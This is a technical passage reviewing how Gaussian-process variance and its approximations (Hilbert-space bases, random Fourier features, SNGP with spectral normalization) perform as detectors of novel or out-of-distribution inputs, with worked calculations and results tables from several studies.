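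The simulations are good evidence that the Hilbert-space approximation can give calibrated uncertainty when the inputs are estimated. However, they used a domain set from the true simulated states and lengthscales, with c at least 1.6 and five extra functions per state. They therefore did not test what happens when the domain is repeatedly reset, and neither the simulations nor the two examples tested novelty detection. Some models with two states and a short lengthscale also needed nearly 2,000 functions and took up to four days to run.

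### Weighting models as data arrive

A deployed system often has to learn from each observation as it arrives. Models with a fixed set of m functions suit this, because the program can update the mean and covariance of the weights in about m² operations per observation and then discard the observation. Waxman and Djurić run several such models side by side. These may use different functions, such as random Fourier features, Hilbert-space sines, polynomials or bell-shaped curves centred on chosen points.

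All models start with equal weight. When a new output y arrives, the program multiplies each model's weight by the probability density the model had assigned to y, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one model assigns a density of 0.5 to every observation and another assigns 0.4, the first has about 5 billion times the weight of the second after 100 observations. Waxman and Djurić set any weight below 10⁻¹⁶ to zero, and it then stays at zero. This would happen to the second model after about 165 observations.

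The ensemble's variance is the weighted average of the models' variances plus the weighted variance of their means. If two equally weighted models predict 1 and −1, each with a variance of 0.1, the combined variance is 1.1. The variance of the means could help detect novel inputs, since models with different functions tend to make different predictions away from the data. But once one model has all the weight, the combined variance drops to 0.1, whatever the other model predicts.

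To follow a changing task, Waxman and Djurić add a small amount, such as 0.001, to the variance of every feature weight before each prediction, so the model gradually forgets old data. They compared these dynamic models with static ones on seven datasets, using the predictive log-likelihood, which is the average log density the model assigned to each output before it arrived. Dynamic models did much better on two robot-arm datasets, where the task changes over time, and worse on data from an unchanging source. No single type of function was best on every dataset.

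An ensemble can also give all its weight to the wrong model before a change becomes apparent. On data from a Kuka robot arm, Waxman and Djurić combined a static and a dynamic version of the same additive Hilbert-space model. The static version received all the weight early on, and the ensemble's average log-likelihood over the whole stream was −403.41. For Gaussian predictions, this score means the root-mean-square error was about 28 times the predicted standard deviation. The static model's variance depends only on the inputs, so it does not rise when the arm's behaviour changes.

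To remedy this, they transfer a fraction of the weight between the static and dynamic versions before each update. When the fraction was 1%, the score rose to 0.55. In the example with densities of 0.5 and 0.4, a model with no weight would reach equal weight after about 14 observations if it became the better one. Ensembles of this kind, with three types of function, had the best log-likelihood on all seven datasets.

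These experiments measured only prediction errors and predictive scores. Forgetting raises the variance but does not necessarily make it useful again for ranking inputs. With 100 random Fourier features, a noise variance of 0.25, an added variance of 0.001 per step and data that cover all feature directions equally, the variance levels off at about 0.16 for familiar and remote inputs alike, instead of approaching zero. In directions that the data do not cover, it keeps growing by 0.001 per step, so 1,000 steps add as much as a prior variance of 1. A fixed threshold would then eventually flag familiar inputs that the system had not encountered for a while.

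### Unvisited states in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and it may miss the best ones unless it seeks out states it has not visited. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) detects such states with random Fourier networks. Each network is a sum of cosines, usually 1,024, with random frequencies and phases, which makes it approximately a random draw from a GP prior. A second network learns to cancel the first at the inputs visited so far, so their sum is close to zero at familiar inputs and should be larger elsewhere. The spread of these sums across eight or ten such pairs measures the uncertainty.

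The method resembles pathwise sampling, but it computes the correction with a trained network instead of the exact kernel, so the correction is not guaranteed to vanish far from the data.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested novelty detection itself, unlike the other three studies. They sorted each of eight standard regression datasets by one input variable and withheld the middle third as OOD. A range check would miss these inputs because they lie between familiar ones. Of the OOD inputs, they included in the AUROC only those on which the model's error exceeded the 90th percentile of its errors on familiar inputs. They also measured the correlation between the model's predicted uncertainty and the size of its error.

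| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.734 | 0.30 |
| Random ordinary networks as the prior | 0.749 | 0.18 |
| Random Fourier networks, lengthscale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.19 |
| Random Fourier networks, lengthscale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.18 |

The Fourier networks were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of the errors better. With a lengthscale of 0.25, the Fourier networks' AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across datasets. This lengthscale had the highest mean AUROC of those tried, so AUROC on new data might be somewhat lower.

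In reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the value of a state (the total reward it can expect from there) partly from its own estimate for the next state. With standard training, the random functions in these estimates act like noise in the reward. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, the resulting uncertainty was nearly the same for frequently visited and unfamiliar states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to predict the reward, to cancel the random functions and to pass on the novelty of later states.

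They tested this change by treating the most visited third of a set of states as familiar and the least visited third as OOD. For the cart and pole, the separate training improved the AUROC across the lengthscales they tried. For Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it helped only at lengthscales of 2.5 and above.

The complete agent also explored more of a spiral maze, and a wider range of Cheetah's velocities, than four other methods. This is weaker evidence about the uncertainty estimates, because exploration also depends on whether the agent can follow the signal. In another maze, when the agent's networks were not partly reset from time to time, it stayed in the region it already knew and left other states unvisited.

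The best lengthscale was 1 in the maze, where the state has two variables, and 7.5 for Cheetah, where it has 17. Diaz-Bone and colleagues say the difference arises because a rapidly varying function is hard to cancel at every visited state when there are many inputs. If it is not fully cancelled, familiar states still look novel, which is the opposite of variance starvation. The researchers chose the lengthscale for each environment from preliminary exploration runs. A novelty detector for a deployed system would need another method, since its users seldom have a representative sample of the novel inputs it will receive.

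## Exact Gaussian processes as novelty detectors

The approximations described so far try to reproduce the variance of the exact GP. Whether that variance detects novel inputs depends on the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, tested this with exact GPs, so approximation error could not affect their results. They were interested in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. With suitable Gaussian priors on the weights, such a network becomes a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide. The kernel of this GP depends on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input.

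### Which kernels follow the data

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two round clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), with a noise variance of 0.02. They compared a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1 with the kernels of several infinitely wide networks.

| Kernel | Where the variance is low | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | Near the training points | Constant prior variance, and covariance that falls with distance |
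| Network of cosine units | Near the training points | Almost a squared exponential kernel plus a constant |
| Network of bell-shaped units | Near the training points and far from the origin | Few bells lie far from the origin, so the prior variance fades there |
| Network of ReLU units | In regions that do not match the data | Prior variance grows with distance from the origin, and covariance depends on angle |

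ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are among the most commonly used. The ReLU network fitted the training data well, so one could not tell from its predictions that its variance was unsuitable. Finite networks of moderate width behaved much like the infinite ones.

In a shorter companion paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) used 50 points from two concentric rings. A good detector should flag both the centre and the gap between the rings. The squared exponential kernel and the bell-shaped units flagged both, but the ReLU networks did not.

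A small calculation shows what goes wrong. For one hidden layer, two input variables and the prior variances used in these experiments, the prior variance of the ReLU network is 1.5 + |x|²/4. Suppose there is one observation at the centre of each cluster:

| Input | Distance to nearest observation | Variance, squared exponential | Prior variance, ReLU | Variance, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), outer part of a cluster | 1.4 | 0.87 | 4.0 | 0.48 |
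| (0, 0), between the clusters | 2.8 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| (20, 20), far away | 25.5 | 1.00 | 201.5 | 56 |

About one in seven points in a cluster lies at least as far from the cluster's centre as (3, 1) does. Yet the ReLU variance is lower in the empty space between the clusters than at (3, 1). It is high enough to flag (20, 20), but only because the prior variance is so large there. The function's value at (2, 2) has a prior correlation of 0.82 with its value at (20, 20), but only 0.72 with its value at the origin, which is much closer.

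Diaz-Bone and colleagues found a related problem in one dimension. Their randomly initialised ReLU networks were nearly straight lines over the range they plotted, so fitting the lines at a few clusters of data removed most of the variation in the gaps between the clusters. The AUROC was still 0.995, compared with 0.997 for random Fourier networks. The variance in the gaps was too small but usually still larger than at the data.

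### Similarity to a density estimate

To explain why the squared exponential kernel works, D'Angelo and Henning write the variance as

v(x) = k(x, x) − Σ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ(x) depend on x and the training inputs. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely the data lie around x by placing a small bump on every training point. The first term is constant for this kernel, so the variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the data. For the ReLU kernel, the first term varies and the bumps are not centred on the training points, so the explanation does not apply.

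The comparison has limits even for the squared exponential kernel. The weights can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With noise-free observations at 0 and 1 and a lengthscale of 1, the second observation has a weight of −0.37 at x = −1. Together the two observations indicate the function's slope, which reduces the variance at greater distances than a density estimate would suggest.

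Vazquez and Bect (2009) proved in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* that as noise-free observations fill any region, however small, the variance under the squared exponential kernel tends to zero everywhere. Functions drawn from this GP are so smooth that their values in any small region determine the rest, so the exact GP can lose its variance far from the data too.

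The loss is slow. Suppose the data determine the function's value and its first p derivatives at one point, in one dimension. Expanding the kernel in powers of x shows that the variance r lengthscales away equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean r² exceeds p:

| Distance in lengthscales | Value only | Value and 3 derivatives | Value and 9 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
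| 2 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The variance reaches half its prior value at about √p lengthscales. Each further derivative requires much more precise data, so noisy observations usually determine only a few. For dense and very accurate data, a Matérn kernel is safer. Vazquez and Bect proved that, with this kernel, the posterior variance at an input tends to zero only if training inputs come arbitrarily close to that input.

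### Generalization against detection

D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalization and high variance on novel inputs can conflict. In their simplest example, a model allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once data from a limited region show which one is correct, no uncertainty remains anywhere. Strong prior knowledge helps the model predict far from the data, but it also removes the variance there.

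They illustrate the conflict with 35 points from a sine wave, over about two periods. A periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential, although the results varied a lot between runs. The log marginal likelihood was also 4.1 higher for the periodic kernel, making the data about 58 times as probable. The usual criterion for choosing a kernel would therefore select the periodic one, whose variance is as low a hundred periods away as at the data.

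The conflict follows from the definition of the variance. If the GP's assumptions are correct, the expected squared error of its prediction at x is v(x). A kernel that gives accurate predictions far from the data must therefore give a low variance there. If the sine wave continues, the low variance is correct, and a warning would be a false alarm for anyone who cares only about errors. If the wave stops just beyond the data, the prediction is wrong despite its low variance. No observation within the two periods can distinguish these cases.

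Whether the periodic kernel fails thus depends on what the test is for. D'Angelo and Henning call an input OOD if it is improbable or impossible under the distribution of the training inputs. By that definition, the periodic kernel fails even when its predictions are perfect.

A kernel can also generalize over a limited distance. In *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025) forecast household electricity use in Portugal with the product of a periodic and a squared exponential kernel. The GP continued the daily pattern beyond its training data, while its variance gradually returned to the prior value. They judged the forecasts useful for only a few days. The squared exponential kernel's lengthscale determines how far the pattern continues past the data, so the user can choose between longer forecasts and earlier warnings.

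There is some evidence of the same conflict in image classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images and to give uncertain predictions on a separate set of images. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. This result may not hold for other ways of improving detection.

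### When distance is meaningful

Distance-based kernels suit novelty detection if nearby inputs really are alike. Diaz-Bone and colleagues make this a condition for using the squared exponential kernel. It often holds when the inputs are a few physical measurements on sensible scales. In their tests on eight regression datasets, random Fourier networks, which approximate this kernel, had at least as high an AUROC as ReLU networks on every dataset. The largest gain was on the Power dataset, from 0.61 to 0.91.

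Pixel distance between images is less useful. D'Angelo and Henning trained GPs on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, treating the labels as the numbers −1 and 1. They used the remaining eight digits as one set of novel inputs and pictures of clothing as another. The results are averages over five pairs of digits:

| Kernel | Accuracy on familiar digits | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
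|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, l = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, l = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, l = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The squared exponential kernel had no clear advantage. For the other digits, the differences were small compared with the variation between pairs, about 0.06. The ReLU network may have done well on clothing partly because its prior variance grows with the size of the pixel values, and clothing pictures tend to be brighter than digits.

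No lengthscale separated novel images from familiar ones, because some novel images were closer to the training images than some familiar test images were. A short lengthscale excluded familiar images, and a long one included novel images. D'Angelo and Henning suggest a measure of distance that reflects similarity between images.

*Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies squared exponential GPs to a chosen representation of the input, and *GP-Adapter* (2026) fits GPs to each class for use with CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Both depend on the representation separating novel inputs from familiar ones.

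### The lengthscale decides what is novel

As in the example with one training point, the variance around an isolated observation levels off after about two lengthscales, even when distance is meaningful. This matters more with many input variables, because typical distances are much larger. If each of D independent variables has a standard deviation of 1, two random inputs are about √(2D) apart, which is 2 for two variables and 14 for a hundred. With a hundred variables, even the nearest of 50,000 training inputs is typically about ten units away. At a lengthscale of 1, almost every new input is therefore well past the distance at which the variance levels off, and the GP gives familiar and novel inputs nearly the same score. Variables in real data are usually correlated, which makes the distances smaller.

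Rounding makes matters worse. Beyond about six lengthscales from a single observation, the difference between the variance and its prior value is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic, and the computer stores exactly 1. Inputs at different distances then tie. The problem is partly avoidable, because one can rank inputs by the reduction in variance instead:

G(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x) / k(x, x)

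Butler and colleagues call this fraction the knowledge score, G. It is 0 where the data have not reduced the model's uncertainty and close to 1 where they have removed nearly all of it. Computers represent numbers very close to 0 much more precisely than numbers very close to 1, so G, if calculated directly, still distinguishes distances up to about 26 lengthscales. This preserves the ranking by distance, but it doesn't help if distance is a misleading measure of novelty.

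Fitting a separate lengthscale to each input variable can create the opposite problem. If a variable has no effect on the training outputs, its fitted lengthscale becomes very long. With a lengthscale of 100 and a noise variance of 0.01, the GP's variance is only 0.02 at an input that differs from a training point by 10 units in that variable. The input is therefore classed as familiar, although the variable might be a temperature that is higher than any in the training data and would affect the output at that level.

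### Changes in the outputs

With fixed hyperparameters, the predictive variance does not depend on the training outputs. Negating every output reverses the sign of the predictions but leaves every variance unchanged. Replacing the outputs with random numbers also leaves the variances unchanged.

*Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) uses this property. Its classification rule uses a separate GP for each class and assigns a new input to the class whose GP has the lowest variance at that input. The labels serve only to sort the training inputs into classes. In their regression tests, Diaz-Bone and colleagues likewise measured novelty with networks trained without labels, and they trained another network to make the predictions.

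A variance test therefore cannot detect a change in the relation between input and output. Detecting such a change requires new outputs. Butler and colleagues propose a procedure that first labels an input "unknown" if its knowledge score is below a threshold. For the other inputs, it compares the observed output with the prediction and reports an anomaly if they differ by too much, for example by more than three predicted standard deviations.

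The first step matters because the comparison has little power where the variance is high. With one observation and s² = 0.01, an output at the training point counts as anomalous if it is more than about 0.4 from the prediction. Two lengthscales away, the limit is 3.0, so almost any output would pass. In a simulation with 50 training points and 1,000 test points, Butler and colleagues found that excluding inputs with low knowledge scores considerably improved the detection of anomalies. They left the choice of threshold to future work. The procedure also works only if the true outputs become available, which may take months when the output is a medical diagnosis or the lifetime of a bearing.

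### Is epistemic uncertainty the right quantity?

The variance v(x) measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could remove. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity for OOD detection. With unlimited training data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty disappears, but inputs from other distributions still exist. In an experiment, they put a Bayesian linear layer on fixed features from an image network and trained it to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data increased, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

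The objection is strongest for models with a fixed number of features, including random-feature GPs, because enough varied data determine all their weights. An exact GP with a Matérn kernel, however, remains uncertain about inputs outside the region its data cover, even with unlimited data, and novelty detection needs this uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning had already noted that uncertainty can remain outside that region, and they questioned whether "epistemic" is the right word for uncertainty that no amount of data from the same distribution can remove.

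Other recent experiments support using epistemic uncertainty, but they address narrower questions. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared several uncertainty measures for classifiers. Mutual information, which measures how much plausible models disagree about the label, was best for OOD detection, while other measures were better for choosing new training examples or deciding when to withhold a prediction. For GP regression with constant noise variance s², the mutual information between the function's value and a new measurement is ½ log(1 + v(x)/s²), so it ranks inputs in the same order as the variance v(x). The comparison covered only uncertainty measures, so it doesn't show whether a detector based on something else would do better.

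Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared Bayesian scores with the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. The Bayesian scores were better when the training set had at most 5,000 images. This agrees with the objection of Li, Lu and colleagues, which implies that the advantage shrinks as the training set grows.

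The disagreement has not changed common practice. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still calls model uncertainty the premier method for OOD detection. *probly* (2026) calls OOD detection a standard task for evaluating epistemic uncertainty and uses it to compare methods on ImageNet. D'Angelo and Henning object to such comparisons when nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do. If the exact variance is a poor detector, an approximation could score higher because of its errors. For Fourier-feature methods, it is therefore worth measuring the AUROC and also comparing the approximate variance with the exact variance on a subset of the data.

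## SNGP: a random-feature Gaussian process on a neural network

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether an image is novel, but the hidden layers of a trained classifier often place similar images close together. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which puts a random-feature GP on top of such layers. SNGP replaces the last layer of an ordinary network with random cosine features and limits the hidden weights so that different inputs keep different representations. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory and reran the image experiments.

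### The argument for distance awareness

A deployed classifier gives probabilities for every input, including inputs from outside the training distribution, where no data show which labels are right. Liu and colleagues look for the prediction that does best if the labels there are as unfavourable as possible. They score predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, or with one of several related scores. For K classes, the best prediction is

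p(y|x) = q(x) · p_in(y|x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Here q(x) is the probability that x comes from the training distribution, and p_in is the prediction the model has learned for such inputs. Suppose a ten-class classifier is 90% confident in its label for an image, but q(x) is only 0.5. The best confidence to report is then 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1, or 50%.

Since the formula contains q(x), Liu and colleagues conclude that a good model needs distance awareness. They define this as some summary of the prediction, such as its variance, being a monotonic function of the average distance between x and the training inputs. The step from q(x) to distance is plausible, but they don't prove it, and average distance is an odd choice. If the training inputs form two equal, tight clusters at −5 and 5, the average distance is 5 both at the clusters and in the empty middle. A GP with a short enough lengthscale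 flags the middle, so it violates the definition but makes a better novelty test.

Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues give the example of a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained to recognize trucks, where a uniform prediction would discard useful information.

Ordinary classifiers are not distance aware. Their last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the hidden representation, so confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes. In two-dimensional tests, an ensemble of ten networks was uncertain only near that boundary and confidently classified a cluster of points far from the training data.

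### Feature collapse

A GP on top of a network can detect a novel input only if the hidden layers keep it apart from familiar ones, and ordinary training does not require this. A network that separates cats from trucks can discard everything else about an image, so a clearly different image may end up with nearly the same representation as a cat, a problem called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with two round clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a point far from both clusters ended up in the same place as one of them. No output layer can correct this, because the two inputs are indistinguishable by the time they reach it.

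Some training objectives even favour collapse. Training a GP jointly with the network beneath it usually means maximising a bound on the marginal likelihood, which includes the complexity penalty log det(K + s²I). For two training inputs and s² = 0.01, this penalty is 0.02 if their kernel value is 0 and −3.2 if it is 0.99. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the two inputs' representations together. SNGP uses the ordinary classification loss, which lacks this term, but according to Liu and colleagues, that loss stretches the representation along the few directions that separate the classes and neglects the others.

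Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two existing models of this kind on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.876 without protection against collapse, and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. The unprotected models also used a different network architecture, which may explain part of the gap.

### Spectral normalization and the distance bound

The protection relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. Suppose that g changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs. By the triangle inequality, one block then multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. For a network h with B blocks,

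(1 − α)ᴮ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᴮ · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents distinct inputs from collapsing to the same representation, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation. With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, distances stay between 0.28 and 3.1 times their original size. With α = 0.5, they can shrink by a factor of up to 4,096, and at α = 1 the lower limit is zero.

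Spectral normalization controls α through the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. After each training step, the program estimates this norm. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound c, the program multiplies the matrix by c divided by the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 12 and c is 6, it halves every weight in the matrix.

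The guarantee does not cover the image networks that Liu and colleagues tested. They set c = 6, while the theorem requires α to be at most 1. The theorem also requires the representation to have as many dimensions as the input, but image classifiers reduce the number. Liu and colleagues explain that the procedure controls the norm of convolutional layers only imprecisely, and that a tighter bound there reduces accuracy. Batch normalization, which SNGP does not constrain, can also undo the limit because it rescales each channel of a layer. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that in ordinary trained networks it stretched 95% of channels by a factor of more than 1, and some by up to about 12.

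Even a strict bound would apply to the distance between images' pixel values. Liu and colleagues show that the bound carries over to a distance based on meaning, but with looser constants where the two distances disagree. For an image classifier, spectral normalization is therefore a way to discourage collapse, and only experiments can establish whether it works.

### The random cosine layer

The GP layer takes the hidden representation h(x) as its input and computes m features:

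φ(x) = √(2/m) · cos(W h(x) + b)

The entries of W are random draws from a Gaussian, and those of b are random phases between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed during training. This variant of random Fourier features uses one cosine per frequency. The logit of each class is φ(x)ᵀβ, where β holds the trainable weights for that class.

In regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior distribution of β is exactly Gaussian. With class labels it is not, so SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose inverse covariance P equals the curvature of the training loss there. For two classes,

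P = I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ φ(x)

The sum runs over the training inputs, and pᵢ is the probability the trained model gives to one of the classes. The weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) replaces 1/s² in the regression formula. An image that the model classifies with 50% confidence counts like a measurement with noise variance 4, and one that it classifies with 99.9% confidence counts like one with noise variance of about 1,000.

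With more than two classes, each class has its own matrix P. To save computation, Liu and colleagues use a single matrix in their experiments, with the highest class probability as pᵢ. The resulting covariance is a lower bound on those of the individual classes, though they call it an upper bound. The highest probability gives the largest weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and larger weights mean less variance.

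The variance then adjusts the class probabilities:

p(y|x) = softmax( logits / √(1 + λ·v(x)) ), with λ = π/8

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 5, the model's confidence is 99.3% when v = 0, 90% when v = 10 and 69% when v = 100. The adjustment does not change which class is most probable, so it does not affect accuracy. One can instead draw random logits from the Gaussian and average the resulting probabilities, which gave similar results.

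Liu and colleagues prove that far from the training data the logits tend to zero and the variance to its maximum, so the prediction becomes uniform. The proof uses the exact squared exponential kernel, which fades with distance, but the random-feature layer approximates that kernel with a finite sum of cosines, which does not fade. They also compare the layer with an exact GP on one-dimensional data in two clusters, over the range −12 to 12. The layer's predictions follow the exact GP closely but show periodic fluctuations, which they attribute to the cosines. Such fluctuations could change how inputs with similar exact variances are ranked.

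### Training and prediction

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw W and b at random and fix them.
2. For each small batch of training examples, update the hidden weights and β by gradient descent on the classification loss plus a penalty on the size of β.
3. After each update, estimate the spectral norm of every constrained hidden weight matrix and rescale those above the bound.
4. During the last pass through the data, start with the identity matrix and add pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ for each example.
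5. Invert the resulting matrix P once.

The hidden layers still change slightly during the last pass, so the features of early and late examples come from slightly different versions of the network. Liu and colleagues found that this made no significant difference.

To classify a new input:

1. Run the network once to obtain h(x), and compute φ(x).
2. Compute the logits φ(x)ᵀβ and the variance φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹φ(x).
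3. Divide the logits by √(1 + λ·v(x)) and apply the softmax.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured 6.25 milliseconds per image for SNGP, 3.91 for a plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

### Recommended settings

Liu and colleagues found that 512 to 2,048 features and a lengthscale of 2.0 are enough in most cases. For the norm bound, they advise trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2, and keeping the smallest that does not reduce accuracy. One further setting, the amplitude σ, scales the variance and so determines how strongly it reduces the confidence. They fit it to held-out familiar data, because a large network fits its own training data too closely. The best values varied widely:

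| Task | Norm bound | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 6 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 6 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet images | 6 | 1 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Bacterial DNA | 10 | 0.001 |

The low sensitivity to the lengthscale is surprising, since the lengthscale largely determines which inputs an ordinary GP treats as novel. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hidden layers adapting to the lengthscale during training. Doubling every hidden representation has the same effect as halving the lengthscale, so the network can learn its own scale. But it learns a scale for classifying the training data well, which may not be the best one for detecting novel inputs.

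Users may still have to adjust the lengthscale. In its current comparison of methods, *probly* uses 1,024 features and a norm bound of 6 for both datasets, but draws the entries of W with a standard deviation of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. With the representation unchanged, these standard deviations correspond to lengthscales of 1 and 20.

### Results from 2020 and 2022

The main image experiments used a Wide ResNet, a standard image network of the time, trained on CIFAR-10. Images from SVHN served as far-OOD inputs and images from CIFAR-100 as near-OOD inputs. For text, Liu and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise requests for 150 chatbot services and tested it on requests that belonged to none of them. They also measured the ECE on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of artificial corruption. All the figures are averages over ten training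 runs:

| Model | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, chatbot requests | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.153 |
| Spectral normalization alone | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.150 |
| GP layer alone | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.100 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 | 0.099 |
| Ensemble of ten plain networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.964 | 0.092 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.973 | 0.042 |

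A single SNGP beat the ensemble of plain networks on SVHN and on chatbot requests, but not on CIFAR-100. When Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead, SNGP raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.799 to 0.846 but barely changed it for CIFAR-10 images, from 0.795 to 0.798. Its clearest gain on images was in calibration. On DNA sequences from 60 classes of bacteria discovered after those in the training data, SNGP raised the AUROC only from 0.640 to 0.672.

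On CIFAR-10, nearly all the improvement came from the GP layer. Adding spectral normalization made no clear difference, since the scores of 0.960 and 0.964 are within the variation between runs. On chatbot requests, spectral normalization raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969, although Liu and colleagues applied it to only one layer of BERT, the one that summarises the sentence just before the output. They did not constrain the other layers because pretraining on large amounts of text already helps those layers preserve distances.

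In the 2020 experiments, spectral normalization appeared to have a larger benefit for images. Liu and colleagues reported an ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 of 0.175 for the GP layer alone and 0.090 for SNGP. In the rerun, the GP layer alone reached 0.100. The later version fits the amplitude to held-out data, which might explain why the GP layer no longer needed spectral normalization to be well calibrated.

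### The variance was not the novelty score

The AUROCs for images use the maximum softmax probability as the score, so an input counts as novel if the model's highest class probability is low. The variance affects this score only through the divisor √(1 + λv), but the GP layer also changes the logits. A plain network's logits can grow without limit as the representation grows, whereas the cosines in the GP layer stay between −1 and 1. The improvement from 0.946 to 0.964 could therefore come partly or even mostly from the change in the logits.

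Liu and colleagues tried three other scores, none of which was the variance. One of them, the Dempster–Shafer score, is high when all the logits are low. It raised SNGP's AUROC on SVHN from 0.960 to 0.982 but did not help on CIFAR-100.

Another was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the data. If SNGP preserved meaningful distances, this score should have worked well. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 0.742 with SNGP, compared with 0.891 with a plain network. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with a GP layer keep more information about image backgrounds, which interferes with the score. Subtracting the distance to the average of all training images, measured relative to their overall spread, raised the AUROC to 0.899. SNGP's representation may therefore preserve differences that don't help show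 whether an image belongs to a new class.

### 1,024 features for 50,000 images

Variance starvation seems likely when SNGP is trained on CIFAR-10, because the 50,000 training images outnumber its 1,024 features by about 49 to 1. Two properties of the classifier could prevent it, though the argument below is based on the formulas, not on experiments.

A trained network typically classifies its training images with very high confidence, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is close to zero for most of them and they add little to P. The training images may also occupy only a few of the 1,024 feature directions. If the network maps each of the ten classes to a tight cluster, and the clusters lie several lengthscales apart, the images occupy only about ten directions.

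The table shows the variance when the data cover all directions equally and when they form ten tight clusters of 5,000 images each. The prior variance is 1, and the model is equally confident about every training image.

| Confidence in training images | Equal coverage, every input | Ten clusters, training images | Ten clusters, remote inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
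| 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 99.99% | 0.995 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

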